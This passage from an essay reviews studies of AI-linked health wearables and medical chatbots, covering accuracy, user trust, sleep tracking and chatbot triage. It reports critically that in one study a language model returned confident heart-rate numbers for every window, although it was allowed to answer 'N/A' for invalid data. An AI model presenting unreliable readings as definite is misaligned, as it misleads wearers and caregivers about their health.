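The language model did better on every row, but the comparison was an easy one. With an average error of 12 beats per minute, someone whose heart rate is 70 might well be told that it is 58 or 82. Random guessing among the three activities would be right about a third of the time. Blood oxygen varies little in healthy people, and a program that always answered 97% might have done about as well. The researchers also set the model to respond with considerable randomness, so it could give different heart rates for the same signal.

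Ahsan and colleagues distinguish coverage from accuracy and argue that gaps in the record undermine trust. Still, as with the failed drawer sensor, the wearer ought to know when a reading is missing. The instructions allowed the model to return "N/A" for invalid data, but it returned numbers for every window.

Twenty university students, aged 19 to 29, then wore the band for four days each. They rated themselves from 1 to 5 before and after:

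| Self-rating | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to health data | 2.15 | 4.00 | +1.85 |
| Attention to heart rate | 2.15 | 3.85 | +1.70 |
| Understanding of health data | 3.05 | 3.60 | +0.55 |
| Trust in AI | 3.25 | 3.80 | +0.55 |
| Taking action about their health | 2.90 | 3.00 | +0.10 |

Students' perceived access to data rose more than three times as much as their perceived understanding of it. This is unsurprising, since half of them had never used a wearable before, and wearing one provides access to data but not necessarily an understanding of it. Ahsan and colleagues describe the gain in understanding as significant but report only averages and spreads for it. They had no comparison group and did not test whether the students could interpret a reading.

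Two of the students' comments suggest why a test would have been worthwhile. One student, who was shocked whenever the sensors reported a high heart rate, said "My judgment is quite wrong". With errors of this size, the sensors may sometimes have been wrong rather than the student. Another said that knowing their heart rate helped them link it with blood glucose, which the band doesn't measure.

The study by Ahsan and colleagues measured opinion. The faults it reveals begin in the data but become harder to notice at each later step, because the model turns a poor signal into a definite number and the chatbot turns that number into advice. A message such as "The band couldn't get a clear reading. Please sit still for a minute" would have been more useful than some of those numbers. Ahsan and colleagues present the band as a wellness aid and warn against using it for diagnosis. They plan a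 second study with 60 people of different ages and literacy levels.

### Checking a reading against the body

Older people with more experience of wearables seem less willing to trust a device over their own judgement. For *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China, aged 61 to 76, who had used a health wearable for at least four months. About half had no more than primary education, and many were managing conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure.

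Before buying, participants judged devices largely by price and brand. One chose a device costing over 300 yuan instead of one costing over 70, because "something that cheap can't really measure accurately". During use, they took busy displays and frequent updates as signs that a device was working. One participant distrusted a screen that showed only a heart rate and preferred one with curves and graphs, but admitted, "I can't really explain what they mean." Another suspected that a device wasn't calculating anything if its numbers stayed the same for long.

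Guardian Angel would do very well by that standard because it always produces a number. Meng and colleagues call the problem an "observability gap": people can see price, polish and activity on the screen, but not the signal quality or missing data that determine whether a reading is trustworthy.

Lag, lost connections and an uncomfortable strap also made people doubt the readings. Discomfort does not necessarily make a sensor less accurate, but some of the doubt was reasonable because a device that keeps disconnecting may lose data.

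With longer use, people compared the readings with how they felt. Wearers believed a watch's report of bad sleep if they were tired, and otherwise paid it little attention. Some worked out when a device was reliable. One found that the heart-rate readings kept up well during a run but were sometimes strange when the wearer was sitting.

This check is sensible and easy, and it works for things people can feel, like a racing heart after exercise. It works badly for high blood pressure, which usually causes no symptoms, so wearers would tend to dismiss a correct warning. Meng and colleagues also point out that a delayed or misleading sensation can reinforce an error. The daughter can't make this check at all. When the phone shows a high heart rate, she doesn't know whether her mother is ill or has just climbed the stairs.

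Meng and colleagues recommend showing signal quality where people already look, such as beside the graph or in the alert. They also suggest stating when readings are least reliable, and whether an alert is a wellness tip or has a clinical basis. These proposals follow well from the interviews, but nobody has tested them on the participants. The study recorded opinions and memories, and the researchers did not check the devices' accuracy.

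#### Feeling better without sleeping better

Self-reports can also be misleading about whether a wearable has helped. In *AI Solutionism and Digital Self-Tracking with Wearables*, Nolasco, Vargo and Kise (2025) discuss their research on people who wore the Oura ring, a sleep tracker, for a year. The users reported that the ring had improved their sleep and habits, but their recorded sleep had not improved.

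This is the closest the evidence on wearables comes to a health outcome, but it has limits. The ring supplied the sleep data, and users' sleep might have worsened without the ring. The advice also came from the ring's ordinary app, not from a conversational language model. In interviews, many long-term users complained that the ring's feedback repeated what they already knew or contradicted how they felt.

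Nolasco and colleagues suspect that people thought they saw improvement because they wanted the ring to work. They suggest that users struggled to interpret its data, and that receiving ready-made insights left them less able to work out what to change. People may instead have understood the advice but been unable to follow it, since some blamed school, work and their social lives. If so, better wording would make little difference.

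### Asking a chatbot what to do

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested medical chatbots with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

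On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement.

The models could nearly always name a relevant condition when tested without a human user, so most of the gap on that task arose during the conversation or afterwards. But they recommended the wrong course of action almost half the time even without a user, so better conversation could solve only part of that problem.

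According to Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the study, the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. Thirty conversations are too few to show how much each problem contributed.

Not all the incomplete answers are the users' fault. Someone without medical training doesn't know which symptoms matter, so a doctor would ask about them. Similarly, if the daughter asks a home system's chatbot why her mother seems confused today, she may not think to mention that the home help found the medicine drawer open. A useful assistant would ask about her mother's medicines.

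This study gives the best evidence about use of those discussed here, because it recorded what people decided and had a control group. But those decisions were about invented patients, so it didn't measure anyone's health. People may describe their own pain more fully than a scenario they have just read, or less clearly if they are frightened. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. According to Nature Asia's summary, existing benchmarks and simulated conversations did not predict the difficulties real people had, so a newer model's higher exam score wouldn't show that those difficulties had been resolved.

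Connecting a chatbot to a smartwatch, as Guardian Angel does with its wristband, would supply some of the facts that people leave out, such as last night's heart rate. Users would still have to report a new pain, a missed meal or a pill they had taken, and the chatbot might treat a faulty reading as a symptom.

A study could separate these faults by giving every participant the same medical scenario, with accurate watch data for one group, noisy data for another and none for a third. If people made worse decisions with noisy data than with none, connecting the watch to the chatbot would be doing harm. If they did badly even with accurate data, better sensors wouldn't help, and the designers would need to improve the chatbot's questions and advice.
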